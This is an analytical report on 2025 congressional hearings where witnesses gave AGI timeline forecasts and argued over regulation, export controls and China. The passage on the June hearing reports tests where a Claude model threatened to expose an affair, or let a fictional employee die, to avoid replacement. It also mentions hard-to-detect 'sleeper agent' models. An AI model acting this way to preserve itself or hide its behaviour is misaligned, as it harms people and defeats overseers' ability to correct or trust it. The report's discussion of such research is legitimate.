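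Alexandr Wang testified beside Schmidt as the founder and chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to leading AI laboratories and the government. He gave no date for AGI in his opening statement. He told Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks of Iowa that the United States was ahead of China in computing power and probably level with it in algorithms, but that China had an "immeasurable lead" in data. He therefore asked for a national reserve of government data for training AI. That conclusion suits a company that sells data, and his main evidence for it was China's spending, which doesn't show how much China's models have improved as a result.

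On energy, Wang mostly wanted reliability. Training a large model takes continuous power, so an enemy that brought down the grid could stop it. He urged Congress to protect the American lead in chips but did not explain how. He also wanted every federal agency to run at least one major project using AI agents, and a single federal standard to replace the states' separate AI rules.

Most members asked about electricity. Democrats pressed the witnesses on President Trump's tariffs and the threat to the tax credits, while Republicans pressed them on permits and power plants. Ocasio-Cortez asked whether families would pay for the data centers through their bills. But Guthrie raised timing. He quoted an article in which Schmidt had written that advances over the next five to ten years would decide which country gained the upper hand, and asked what that meant militarily. Schmidt described swarms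 of intelligent drones and cyberattacks that nobody could foresee.

Schmidt asked Representative Gary Palmer of Alabama whether he would act now if he knew "with certainty" that in five years China could launch cyberattacks against which America had no defense. Palmer said he would. Schmidt gave a second example, about autonomous weapons, and then presented both as forecasts, saying, "I am telling you those now." Neither Palmer nor Guthrie asked him what he based the forecasts on.

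Representative Cliff Bentz of Oregon asked what winning would mean. The Manhattan Project had set out to build a bomb, he said, so what was the goal in AI? Wang replied that AI could help the economy, science and the military. When Bentz asked for the best argument that the race was existential, Wang said that China could use the technology, over time, to "effectively take over the world". Bentz still found the goal less clear than he would have liked. He had a point, because a forecast of when the race will end is of little use to a committee that doesn't know what counts as winning.

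### Toner's case for secrecy and scrutiny

Toner testified on May 7 to a House Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Representative Darrell Issa of California. In 2024 she had reported what unnamed insiders believed, but this time she cited public forecasts by chief executives. The House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025) records her saying that the executives claimed they would reach AGI "within the next 2-5 years", that this was not just marketing hype, and that many top researchers agreed.

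The notes to her written statement, published by her employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quote three of them. Amodei thought AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was most likely to arrive in 2026 or 2027. Altman thought AGI would probably arrive during the current president's term, which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thought AGI was probably three to five years away.

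Named forecasts are easier to check than anonymous ones, but these three predict different events. Amodei gave the earliest date for the most demanding target. His target goes well beyond AGI as Toner's written statement uses the term, which is AI as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. If he was right, AGI in her sense would arrive even sooner. A member who heard only "2-5 years" would not have known that the executives' forecasts differed by several years, or that one of them was describing something closer to superintelligence.

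Toner said that even if a timeline of two to five years was too optimistic, the possibility of human-level AI in the foreseeable future should push Congress to act. She concluded that the government had a critical national security interest in protecting the companies' trade secrets, and an equally critical one in understanding and monitoring what they were building. Both conclusions follow fairly naturally from the premise, because as AI becomes more powerful, stolen models become more valuable, and officials who wait for a product launch may learn too late what a company can already do.

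A company that reveals more about its work may also reveal its secrets. Toner answered that the information companies should protect barely overlaps with the information they should disclose. She wanted to protect the models themselves, the methods for making them and the data that go into them. She wanted more openness about test results, the goals that developers train models to pursue, safety practices and how companies use AI internally, along with protection for whistleblowers. Where the two kinds of information did overlap, companies could tell the government through secure channels, or let independent auditors inspect the material on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. In September 2024 she had wanted developers to disclose their training data, but she now told Representative Jamie Raskin of Maryland that she would not necessarily ask for that.

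John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, saw more danger in disclosure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump had revoked, would have required some companies to tell the government how they protected their models. Villasenor said that a database of this information would be a target list for spies, and that hackers would get into it. This is a serious objection to Toner's secure channels, since the government would still have to store what it received, but a weaker one to auditors who never take the material away. Villasenor also conceded to Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia that some transparency rules would not involve trade secrets, and that Congress could generally write rules that avoided them.

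He rejected both the premise that AI threatens humanity's existence and the idea that the government should slow AI to a pace policymakers can manage. He did not discuss the two-to-five-year forecast, and the members did not prompt him to. Nine of them asked questions that morning, but none asked Toner which executives she meant, what evidence those executives had or whether she believed them. Issa later sent written questions to the other four witnesses but, according to the committee's list, none to her.

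Another witness, former Department of Energy cybersecurity official Nicholas Andersen, used the same numbers as a deadline for security work. He said he believed the country had "2-5 years to close the most dangerous gaps" in its defenses against Chinese theft. He did not connect this deadline to AGI, but a member listening to both witnesses could easily have taken his figure as confirmation of the executives' forecasts.

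The members were more interested in what the government should do. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky asked whether companies should have to cooperate with national security agencies. Toner said probably not, though she wanted Congress to fund and expand the voluntary testing and sharing of threat information. She went further on disclosure in her written requests, because she thought Congress could require it by law. Johnson asked whether the fear of losing to China was a good reason not to regulate. Toner said it was not and repeated the case for regulation she had made to Hawley.

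Issa went further than Toner at the end of the hearing. He argued that because export controls kept the most powerful chips from America's enemies, American companies that used those chips had entered a bargain and "really must work with the government" to protect what they made with them. He asked whether that was fair, heard no objection and declared a consensus. Issa had opened the hearing by warning against forced disclosure of trade secrets, so he apparently thought companies could be obliged to cooperate with the government on security without having to disclose their secrets to it or to the public.

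### Altman's second appearance

Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee the next day, alongside Brad Smith of Microsoft and the heads of the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the chairman, had called the hearing to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance (Senate Commerce Committee, *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th*, 2025).

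In 2023 Altman proposed a licensing agency for the most capable systems. In spring 2025 he stressed that ill-considered rules should not hold back American AI, and most of the lawmakers were friendly, according to *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (Goldman, 2025). Tech Policy Press, which published a transcript, described a "notable shift in posture".

Altman was also the least enthusiastic of the four witnesses about a much milder measure. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat, asked whether the industry needed standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and mostly voluntary guidelines. The other three said yes. Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).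 Wang, who opposed heavy regulation, had asked the House a month earlier to give NIST more money and staff for this work.

Altman's view of timing had moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 he told senators that AGI might take a long time, and he argued for a license on the grounds that it was approaching. By May 2025 he was saying publicly that it would probably arrive within four years. By his own earlier reasoning, the case for a license had become stronger. He may have changed his mind about how much harm rules would do after DeepSeek showed how close Chinese companies were. He may also have seen that this committee was unlikely to create an agency, or decided that OpenAI would do better without one. These explanations are compatible, and his testimony doesn't show how much each mattered.

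Altman's definition of AGI had also become easier to meet. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". Unlike the definition in OpenAI's charter, this one does not require autonomy or better-than-human performance, and it covers many fields instead of most paid work. An AI system could therefore meet the 2025 definition years before it met the charter's, which makes predictions of AGI by January 2029 more likely to come true under the newer definition.

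Senators seem not to have asked OpenAI's chief executive which definition of AGI his forecast used, though the hearing was a good opportunity to do so. GeekWire's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ChatGPT will probably not replace Google* (2025) reported that Cruz asked about internet search. Senator John Curtis of Utah, according to his office's *Senator emphasizes Utah as a destination for AI infrastructure*, asked how to protect electricity customers from higher bills and how AI could help small businesses. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary by the consultancy Tiber Creek Group, lists about a dozen topics from the session, including export controls, deepfakes, copyright and wireless connectivity. The list does not include AGI's arrival, though a senator could have mentioned it in passing.

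### Why the same forecast supported opposite requests

Schmidt and Toner both told members that prominent people expected human-level AI within about five years. They asked Congress for different things, neither of which follows from the forecast alone. Schmidt wanted it to help companies build faster with only light regulation, while Toner wanted it to find out what the companies were building.

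They differed first over what to fear. Schmidt thought the worst outcome was China reaching superintelligence before the United States, and on that view every month of delay adds to the danger. Toner also took competition with China seriously, but wanted officials to watch for risks in the American systems themselves. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary who testified beside Schmidt, agreed with him that AI was "underhyped" and concluded that government weapons experts should have to vet new models before release. He worried about a terrorist using an American model, which building the model sooner would not prevent.

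Schmidt's position also depends on the claim that a small lead is decisive. He told Representative Randy Weber of Texas that if progress is nearly vertical, a competitor who is six months behind can almost never catch up. Suppose AI doubles in ability every month. A country six months behind then has systems only one sixty-fourth as capable as the leader's, but it still reaches the leader's present level six months later. To stay ahead permanently, the leader has to use the gap to stop its rival or speed up its own research even more. That might happen, particularly if AI takes over the research, but it is a further assumption. Schmidt's account of DeepSeek counts against it, since he said that nobody had expected the company to match some of the top models.

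DeepSeek's success also raises the question of whether a lead can survive copying. Several witnesses suspected the company of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Benjamin Jensen, who testified with Toner, called it "straight-up stealing". Toner thought distillation was common and in a legal gray area, and that DeepSeek had also done real engineering of its own. If a rival can copy or steal a new model within weeks, building it sooner brings little advantage, and security should come before speed. Schmidt argued the opposite, telling Representative Gus Bilirakis of Florida that the best answer was "more offense, not more defense".

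The remaining disagreement is about how much delay rules would cause and how much the country could accept. A two-month safety test would leave the United States ahead if its lead is a year, but could put China ahead if the lead is one month. Altman and Villasenor worried about rules that would slow American companies, whereas Toner believed that disclosure need not slow them at all. She also thought that export controls on advanced chips were holding China back, while Jensen told the same subcommittee that they had been utterly futile. Members who accepted the short timeline still had to decide whether Toner or Jensen was right about the chips before they could tell how much delay was acceptable.

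## The June 2025 hearing of the House committee on competition with China

The dispute over chip exports came up again on June 25, 2025, seven weeks after Altman's second appearance. This time a witness gave a date for the technology that the United States and China were racing to build. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee that powerful AI, which the company describes as a "country of geniuses in a data center", could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027, about eighteen months after the hearing.

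Sixteen members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attended the 100-minute hearing, and fourteen asked questions, according to the official transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The chairman, John Moolenaar of Michigan, opened by describing a new Cold War with AI at its center. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, showed a clip from one of the *Matrix* films in which people fight a rogue AI army. He called the army a form of AGI, which he defined as AI that meets or exceeds human capabilities and can act without human intervention. He wanted companies in the United States and China to hold back such systems until "we know it is safe", and said he was working on an AGI Safety Act.

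### Clark's date

Clark had led policy at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic, where he ran policy when he testified. As a current insider, he could know about his company's unreleased work, and he represented a business with a large stake in what Congress did.

In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) called the country of geniuses "a useful conceptual framework" for AI well beyond the systems of the day. The image makes a poor test because he did not say what the geniuses would have to do without help, or how anyone would know they had arrived.

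Amodei's own forecast, which Toner had cited to another House panel in May, gave about the same date. Both forecasts came from the same company, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

Clark restated the forecast four times under questioning and once more in writing, and it grew stronger or weaker depending on the question.

| Occasion | When | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "could be buildable" |
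| To Representative Darin LaHood, on state AI laws | The next 18 months or so, probably the end of 2026 | "going to be built" |
| To Representative Seth Moulton, also on state laws | "single-digit years" | "going to get built" |
| To Representative Jill Tokuda, on the costs AI imposes on society | "several years" | "if we are right" |
| To Representative Ro Khanna, on testing | The end of 2026 or early 2027 | "arrives" |
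| Written answers in September | 2026 to 2027 | "we expect" |

Clark's opening statement said powerful AI "could be buildable" by early 2027. That could still be right if no such system had appeared by then, because a company might have the means to build one and not do it. What he told LaHood would be wrong in that case. "Single-digit years" is consistent with both statements but covers anything up to 2034. Clark plainly meant the same forecast each time, and people phrase things loosely when they answer on the spot. But anyone checking his forecast has to choose a version, and his opening statement is the most cautious about whether anyone would actually build such a system.

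His reply to Tokuda is the hardest part of his testimony to reconcile with the rest. He said that Congress would need to be ready in three or four years to discuss how powerful AI was changing society. By his own timeline, that discussion could start two years after powerful AI arrived.

Clark gave no reasons for the date, and nobody asked for any. The closest he came to evidence was in an addendum to his written testimony, where he used Anthropic's test results to show how far DeepSeek trailed American companies. In one test, models had to write code that would make another AI model train faster. A Claude model from October 2024 achieved a median speedup of about 26%. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, reached 200%, and an experienced human engineer reached 400%. Scores on a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens also rose, from about 50 out of 100 for a model released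 in February to more than 80 for one released in May.

The first result matters for when AGI might arrive, because AI that speeds up AI research could bring everything else forward. But it covers a single programming task with a result that a computer can measure, and an engineer who does that task well may be no good at deciding what research to do. The figures would still have given the members something to ask about.

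### Eighteen months of work

Clark mainly asked Congress to tighten controls on selling advanced chips to China and to restrict exports of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A short timeline strengthens the case for controls because they would have to hold for only a few years, but it also weakens the case because, as Clark acknowledged, they would take time to have their full effect. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official on the same panel, told Representative Ashley Hinson of Iowa that chips had kept reaching China after the government introduced controls in 2022, because enforcement took so long.

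In Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek's models were about six months behind the best American models at release. If that gap held and Clark's date was right, a Chinese company would have powerful AI around the middle of 2027.

He also wanted the government to get better at testing AI for threats to national security and for misbehavior by the models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute at NIST, would do this work, though its tests were still voluntary. He told Khanna that the country would ideally have standard tests for national security risks within a year, before powerful AI arrived.

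Clark said the AI industry alone would need 50 gigawatts of new generating capacity by 2027. Schmidt had estimated 29 gigawatts by the same year. According to figures that Representative Ritchie Torres of New York read out, the whole country had added only slightly more than 50 gigawatts in 2024. A power plant that opened in the middle of 2027 would be too late to help train a system finished that January, but it could help run one. Each genius in the data center would be a copy of a model that needs chips and power, so electricity would limit how many could run. Clark told Torres that without energy "we lose this race", but would not say which sources he preferred.

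Clark's remaining request was for federal agencies, especially intelligence agencies, to use more AI. He proposed giving every federal worker an AI assistant, and complained that buying through intermediaries added 4 to 24 months to a purchase. With a 24-month delay, software ordered on the day of the hearing would arrive after the date when Clark expected powerful AI. His complaint follows from his forecast, but it also suits Anthropic, which already supplied a version of Claude to all 18 intelligence agencies.

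### Beall's two races

Beall came from the AI Policy Network, where he ran government affairs, rather than from an AI developer. He had earlier helped launch the Pentagon's Joint AI Center and co-founded Gladstone AI, a firm concerned with the security of advanced models.

He told the committee that the United States was in two races with China. The first was for commercial dominance, which he thought people understood, since great powers have always competed for economic, military and geopolitical advantage. He described the second, toward superintelligence, as "humanity against time". He said that any country that built superintelligence under present conditions could cause a crisis, because people might lose control of it or use it to destroy power grids and create incurable viruses.

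Beall (2025) was starker in his written statement. He called the crisis "existential", said the two countries might need a treaty, and wrote that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". In his oral testimony, he left out the treaty and the line about survival. He spoke of assuring American victory and asked for a "narrow dialogue" with China if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent. He may have judged that this committee would not be receptive to a treaty with China.

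Beall said nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but that people were hearing of a "San Francisco consensus" that it might come before anyone was ready. Like Toner, he was relaying what others in the industry believed. He later told Moulton that superintelligence was a theoretical technology that might arrive in the next several years.

He recommended that Congress protect, promote and prepare. Protecting meant keeping American technology out of China, where smugglers had taken an estimated 100,000 advanced chips the year before. Promoting meant spreading American AI at home and abroad through "deregulation and acceleration". Preparing meant setting up a classified program to assess whether people might lose control of AI systems or turn them into weapons.

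This plan works only if the United States can speed up in one race without speeding up in the other. That seems doubtful, since the two races use the same chips and engineers and, so far, largely the same models. A company that trains a better model to win customers has probably also moved closer to superintelligence. Beall's answer, as far as he gave one, was to go fast until the tests showed danger and then talk to China. That approach would depend heavily on tests the government had yet to develop, and on China agreeing to stop when it might believe it was about to lose.

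Beall gave a better argument to LaHood, an Illinois Republican. He said that relative speed is what matters in a race, so the United States could keep its lead without going as fast as possible if it slowed China down. A member who believed in short timelines could therefore support some safety rules, provided that the export controls worked.

### Mahnken's refusal to predict

Thomas Mahnken, who runs the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defense research institute, offered no forecast. In *Testimony Before Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party*, Mahnken (2025) wrote that it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop, when people would adopt it or what would follow. He called this point fundamental and did not mention Clark's date.

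Mahnken thought the United States could fail in two ways. It could let China keep stealing its innovations and data, or it could "take counsel of our fears" and slow down until China overtook it. When Representative Dusty Johnson of South Dakota asked whether putting too much weight on safety could slow development, Mahnken said "Absolutely." He worried more that Americans would hold themselves back by dwelling on everything that might go wrong. He suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation, though he gave no evidence for this.

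Mahnken's two main points are in tension. If nobody can predict how AI will develop, nobody can rule out powerful AI by early 2027, and it is hard to be confident that fear is more dangerous than haste. He could reply that the rivalry with China is a fact while superintelligence is speculation, and that a government should give more weight to the danger it can see. That rule is sensible for most defense planning, but it works less well when the speculative danger would be far larger if real and might leave no time to correct the mistake.

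Mahnken also described China as a "fast follower" that feeds on other countries' innovations. He asked for both greater speed and better security. If his description is right, speed would achieve little without better security, because faster innovation would also give China more to copy.

In reply to Representative Zach Nunn of Iowa, Mahnken warned of a danger that does not depend on AGI. He said the Chinese military treats war as a science with correct answers, so its commanders might trust an AI system's answer on the best way to take Taiwan. If the answer was wrong, trusting it could be a way for them "to not win a war but get into a war".

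### Members who asked about losing control

Krishnamoorthi, Torres, Tokuda and Neal Dunn of Florida were the only four of the fourteen questioners to use the terms AGI or superintelligence. A fifth, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, described the process that many forecasters expect to lead to such systems. None of the fourteen repeated Clark's date.

Moran, a Republican, said he understood that AI systems would soon be able to do their own research and development. He asked how the United States could make use of this while keeping China from doing the same. Clark wanted the intelligence agencies to find out whether Chinese systems could already do such research. He added that nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if that system very occasionally attempts blackmail.

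Moran then asked what red line China must not cross. Beall put it at the point where an AGI-level system could take control of its own destiny and build its successors. Moran agreed at once, but Beall had described where danger begins in any country and did not say what Washington should do if China got there. Automated AI research also has no obvious starting point. In Anthropic's speedup test, DeepSeek's latest model scored 8.5%, compared with 200% for Claude, and AI may take over research one task at a time. To enforce Beall's line, a government would first have to decide how much automation was too much.

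Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether any country's loss of control, including America's, could produce an independent AGI or superintelligence that the whole world would have to contend with. Of the questions asked that morning, this last one fits least well with the idea of a race, because if the answer is yes, it hardly matters who was ahead. She had spent most of her five minutes on budget cuts and on whether AI companies should help pay for the infrastructure they use, so she had to request the answers in writing. Clark's published answers cover questions from two other members but not hers.

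Dunn, a Republican, was worried about an experiment that Clark had described in his opening statement. Anthropic had set up Claude Opus 4 as an assistant at a fictional company. It gave the model emails implying that the company would soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major developer did similar things in tests, though not yet in the real world.

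Dunn asked whether he should worry that his computer might one day use his banking data against him. Clark told him not to, because AI companies research this kind of risk and publish their findings. Publishing the research would alert people to a problem but would not ensure that anyone fixed it. Dunn also asked about Chinese models that might behave well for six months and then change. Clark said that such a "sleeper agent" was very hard to find and that checking a single model would take one of Anthropic's teams a month, and Dunn said he was not sure he felt a lot better.

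Krishnamoorthi had already raised a grimmer test, in which a model allowed a fictional employee to die so that it could avoid replacement. Clark first spoke of edge cases and published research, and confirmed the result only when Krishnamoorthi pressed him. (The congressman had also called him "Mr. Claude" by mistake.)

These experiments are relevant to how ready AI developers would be if Clark was right, but they are not evidence of when powerful AI will arrive.

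### Members who wanted to win

Torres, a New York Democrat, took superintelligence seriously and drew the opposite conclusion from Beall. He said the first country to reach it would probably be the superpower of the century, and that the United States should pursue dominance in AI with the urgency of the Manhattan Project. Clark accepted only part of the comparison, saying that private companies had created this technology but that the project's organizers had been right to concentrate the essential resources inside the United States.

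Torres spent the rest of his time on energy. He said China was adding eight times as much generating capacity as the United States, while Congress was about to repeal most of the tax credits for clean energy. According to an analysis he cited, the repeal would endanger nearly 800 planned projects with more than 156 gigawatts of capacity, about three times what Clark had asked for. (Solar and wind farms produce well below their capacity on average, so the real multiple is smaller.) Torres did not ask Beall, who thought nobody could win the race, why anyone should want to win it.

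Johnson, a Republican, said the morning's testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". He then told Beall, "You noted that if we lose this race, it could trigger a global crisis," and concluded, "We have got to win." Beall had said that a crisis could follow if any country, particularly a hostile one, built superintelligence, not only if the United States lost the race.

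Johnson then asked Clark how much getting safety right would slow the country down. Clark said that Anthropic had so far seen no tradeoff between safety and speed. He said that people buy cars partly because they have airbags and seat belts, so safety had made the car market bigger, and he expected the same of AI.

This is a good argument about Beall's first race, in which customers prefer products they can rely on. It is weaker for the second, because a customer who wants help with spreadsheets gains little from a month of testing for sleeper agents. The comparison also suggests more regulation than Clark was asking for, since federal law requires carmakers to install airbags and seat belts. Clark also seemed to acknowledge a tradeoff when he later said Khanna's question showed how hard it is to weigh safety against moving as fast as possible.

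### Members who wanted rules

Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. LaHood asked the witnesses whether the lack of a moratorium would hold the country back, and Clark answered with the firmest version of his forecast. He said such powerful systems were coming so soon that there had to be a federal solution, and that without a federal solution, an accident could lead to extreme overregulation.

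Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, brought Clark back to the subject. Clark said it was hard to convey how little time there was to act, and that if Congress passed no federal framework, it should leave open the option of acting through the states. Moulton hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes at the end of the week. He was the only person that morning to use the forecast as a reason to vote a particular way. The reasoning holds up, because on Clark's dates, a moratorium that began in 2025 would have lasted more than eight years after powerful AI arrived.

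Moulton also wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI, to limit the most extreme things America's adversaries might do with it. When he asked Mahnken which norms should be non-negotiable, Mahnken said he wished he had an answer, but uncertainty about AI meant the world was far from such an agreement. Beall said the United States had to know what it wanted on AI-designed weapons that might upset the nuclear balance, autonomous weapons, and superintelligence. Moulton thought the country had to win the race before it could set the rules, though if Clark was right, there would be little time to do both in sequence.

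Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Clark whether some high-risk uses of AI needed mandatory checks by an outside party, even if those checks only verified that a company was meeting its own standards. Clark said it was too early, because experts had to design and agree on the tests before Congress could consider whether voluntary testing was enough.

That reply did not address Khanna's minimal version, which needs no agreed tests because the company has already written the standard. It is also hard to reconcile with Clark's timetable. If experts took the year he allowed them, Congress would turn to the question in mid-2026 and have six to nine months to pass a law before powerful AI arrived. Grassley's whistleblower bill has gone much longer than that without a vote.

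### Chips, theft and jobs

The remaining members asked questions that did not depend on how soon AGI might arrive. Moolenaar asked about chip smuggling, Cold War export controls and how to attract foreign researchers safely. Mahnken told him that the controls on nuclear technology had worked fairly well because a small group of people held a well-defined set of materials and knowledge. He warned that export controls would not be enough, though he did not mention that neither condition holds for AI.

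Representative André Carson of Indiana asked about propaganda. Nunn asked whether the country was ready for a cyberattack that used AI, and warned that Chinese companies were trying to lock developing markets into their systems. Hinson was concerned about Chinese theft. She also asked how Anthropic managed conflicts of interest, meaning its staff's links to the Biden administration and to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI risk. She did not mention the company's commercial interest in selling AI.

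Representative Shontel Brown of Ohio asked which workers were most at risk. Clark said that businesses mainly used Claude for programming and paperwork, and that for now AI mostly made people more productive. Khanna also asked him about jobs, and Clark recommended that Congress begin by collecting more data from AI companies. When Khanna asked for other ideas, Beall said he feared a future in which people were "not just unemployed, but they are unemployable".

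### Clark's written answers

In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) replied to Moulton and to Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan on September 10, eleven weeks after the hearing. By then the government had decided to license Nvidia's H20 chip for export to China, and he wrote most urgently about that decision.

The H20's fast memory makes it well suited to running existing models. Clark cited estimates that it ran them about twice as well as Huawei's competing chip, and 20% better than a more famous Nvidia chip that the United States barred China from buying. In June, Torres had suggested that the original controls limited a chip's computing power but neglected its memory. Clark warned that large-scale exports would help China during "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". His worry makes sense if powerful AI means a country of geniuses, because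 a government with such a model would still need a huge number of chips to run the copies.

Clark's answers also bear on Toner's disagreement with Jensen in May over whether export controls worked. Clark pointed out that DeepSeek's founder had cited a shortage of advanced chips as a problem, and that the company had reportedly delayed its next model after trying to train it on Huawei chips. This favors Toner's view that the controls worked. But Clark also said that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six while controls were in force. He thought DeepSeek had probably bought the chips used for R1 before the government tightened the rules in October 2023. If so, R1 is evidence that controls take time to work.

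Stevens wrote that Claude "consistently" refused dangerous questions about biological weapons that R1 would answer. But in the figures Clark gave her, the two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12 of 24 such questions, while the updated R1 refused 4. Clark did not point out that Claude had refused only about half. He conceded that DeepSeek's R1 models were not capable enough to create materially new risks to national security.

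She also asked whether Congress should consider licenses for openly released models when national security was at stake. Clark replied that the government should be able to test all advanced models, and said nothing about licenses.

Moulton had asked which international norms on the military use of AI should be non-negotiable. Clark wrote that a person should remain involved in high-risk decisions. To promote such norms, he recommended stronger export controls, faster adoption of AI by American security agencies, and a law to make CAISI permanent. He argued that the controls would preserve American bargaining power, but he did not say what the United States should bargain for.

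### Whether Washington was waking up

That week, *Washington is waking up to AGI*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported that members had shown an awareness that "would have been unthinkable just months ago". It cited Krishnamoorthi's planned bill and the questions from Tokuda, Moran, Dunn, Khanna and Moulton. *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025), a post to people who lobby on AI, argued that policymakers already knew AI was a big deal and now needed to hear what to do about it.

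Transformer acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking, since Congress still seemed ready to block state AI laws for a decade. One of the newsletter's main pieces of evidence is also weaker than it looks, because it quoted Johnson saying that anybody who felt no urgency was not paying attention, but ended the quotation just before he explained that the urgency was about winning.

The transcript also supports a harsher reading. Members and witnesses spent most of the morning on the contest between democracy and authoritarianism, with little discussion of what winning would involve, and Clark repeatedly backed away from his own warning. He told Dunn not to worry and told Khanna that it was too early for compulsory checks. He asked for more data on jobs, although Amodei had publicly predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. When Hinson asked about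 conflicts of interest, Clark said that Anthropic had a simple goal, to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on".

Clark had reason to be careful, because Hinson's question suggested that some members already suspected Anthropic of political motives, and a more frightening witness might have persuaded fewer of them. But he was the best placed of the three witnesses to know how close powerful AI was, and his caution meant that he made few demands to match the very short deadline he gave members.

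Several members from each party asked serious questions about losing control of AI, which hardly anyone had done at the spring hearings, but nearly everyone in the room agreed that the priority was to beat China. People who followed the hearing through the news would mostly have noticed the agreement on China. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* focused on Johnson's question and quoted Mahnken's answer but not Clark's. It did not mention Clark's date, and neither did Semafor's *Beating China in AI is half the battle* (2025), although Semafor had interviewed him before he testified.

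The members who spoke up were also unusual. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a later survey, used AI models to search for every member's public statements on the subject and score them. The survey describes this method as noisy, but it found that few members of Congress had publicly taken AGI seriously, and that those who had did not divide along ideological lines.

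## How the timeline forecasts compare with events up to December 2026

By early December 2026, the dates for two of the forecasts that witnesses gave Congress had passed, and both forecasts look roughly right. Amodei's, from July 2023, was about biological weapons, and Schmidt's, from April 2025, was about mathematics, so their accuracy doesn't establish when AGI will arrive. Clark's date for powerful AI falls this winter. Most of the other forecasts are for dates still years away, and some could not be proved wrong by any event.

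| Witness and date | Claim | Kind of statement | When it can be judged | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2023 | AGI is not that close: "Maybe let's say it's 50 years" | Loose estimate | 2073 | Looks much too long |
| Altman, May 2023 | AGI "may take a long time" | No date | Never | None possible |
| Amodei, July 2023 | A "substantial risk" in two to three years that AI without safeguards could supply every missing step in making a biological weapon | Conditional risk with a date | July 2026, or the end of 2026 on the dates he gave Hawley | Two developers added safeguards in 2025 in case their models could help |
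| Amodei, July 2023 | "Truly autonomous" AI would take longer, but maybe not much longer | Rough estimate | No clear date | Partly here |
| Bengio, July 2023 | Human-level AI in a few years to a couple of decades | Range | About 2043 | Open, with the early end looking likelier |
| Bourgon, December 2023 | A growing number of researchers think human-level AI increasingly likely within a decade | Report of others' beliefs | 2033 | Open |
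| Saunders, September 2024 | AGI is "plausible" in "as little as three years" | Early end of a range | September 2027, though a miss would not refute it | Large gains, with gaps in judgment and reliability |
| Saunders, September 2024 | At least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous in about three years | Probability | February or September 2027 | Outside evaluators judged one such risk low in mid-2026 |
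| Toner, September 2024 | Many insiders expect AGI in 10 or 20 years, some in one to three | Report of others' beliefs | 2025 to 2027 for the short range, 2034 to 2044 for the long one | The one-year end was too early |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | AI mathematicians as good as top graduate students within a year | Flat prediction | April 2026 | Surpassed by autumn 2026 |
| Schmidt, April 2025 | "Some people" expect human-level AI in three to four years, and the industry expects superintelligence within a decade | Report of others' beliefs | 2028 to 2029, and 2035 | Open |
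| Toner, May 2025 | Chief executives claim AGI "within the next 2-5 years" | Report of others' beliefs | May 2027 to May 2030 | Open |
| Clark, June 2025 | Powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Statement of possibility | About March 2027 | Close in some abilities, well short in others |
| Mahnken, June 2025 | Predicting AI is "difficult, if not impossible" | Refusal to forecast | Not applicable | Specialist forecasters have since made large errors |

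### Amodei's warning about biology

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, 22 months after Amodei testified, under stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company could no longer rule out that the model could give serious help to someone with a basic technical education who wanted a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so. In July OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, treating it as "High" in biological capability, the level that Saunders had linked to helping novices. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice in this way.

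Both decisions fall within the period Amodei gave Hawley, 2025 or 2026. They are some evidence for his forecast, because safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers, including biologists. But a company's decision to act on a possible danger doesn't show that the danger is real.

Test scores don't settle the question either. Clark reported in June 2025 that both the Claude models and DeepSeek's R1 models outperformed human experts on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons. This doesn't show that the models had all the missing pieces, because answering hard questions is very different from guiding someone through months of laboratory work. Clark did not think R1 created materially new risks.

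In his warning, Amodei assumed a lack of safeguards, and R1, which anyone could download, had very few. If Chinese models stayed about six months behind American ones, as Clark had found, a freely available model would have matched Claude Opus 4 by around the end of 2025. No large-scale biological attack that relied on AI is publicly known. Perhaps hardly anyone has tried, or the materials and laboratory work are a bigger obstacle than the missing knowledge.

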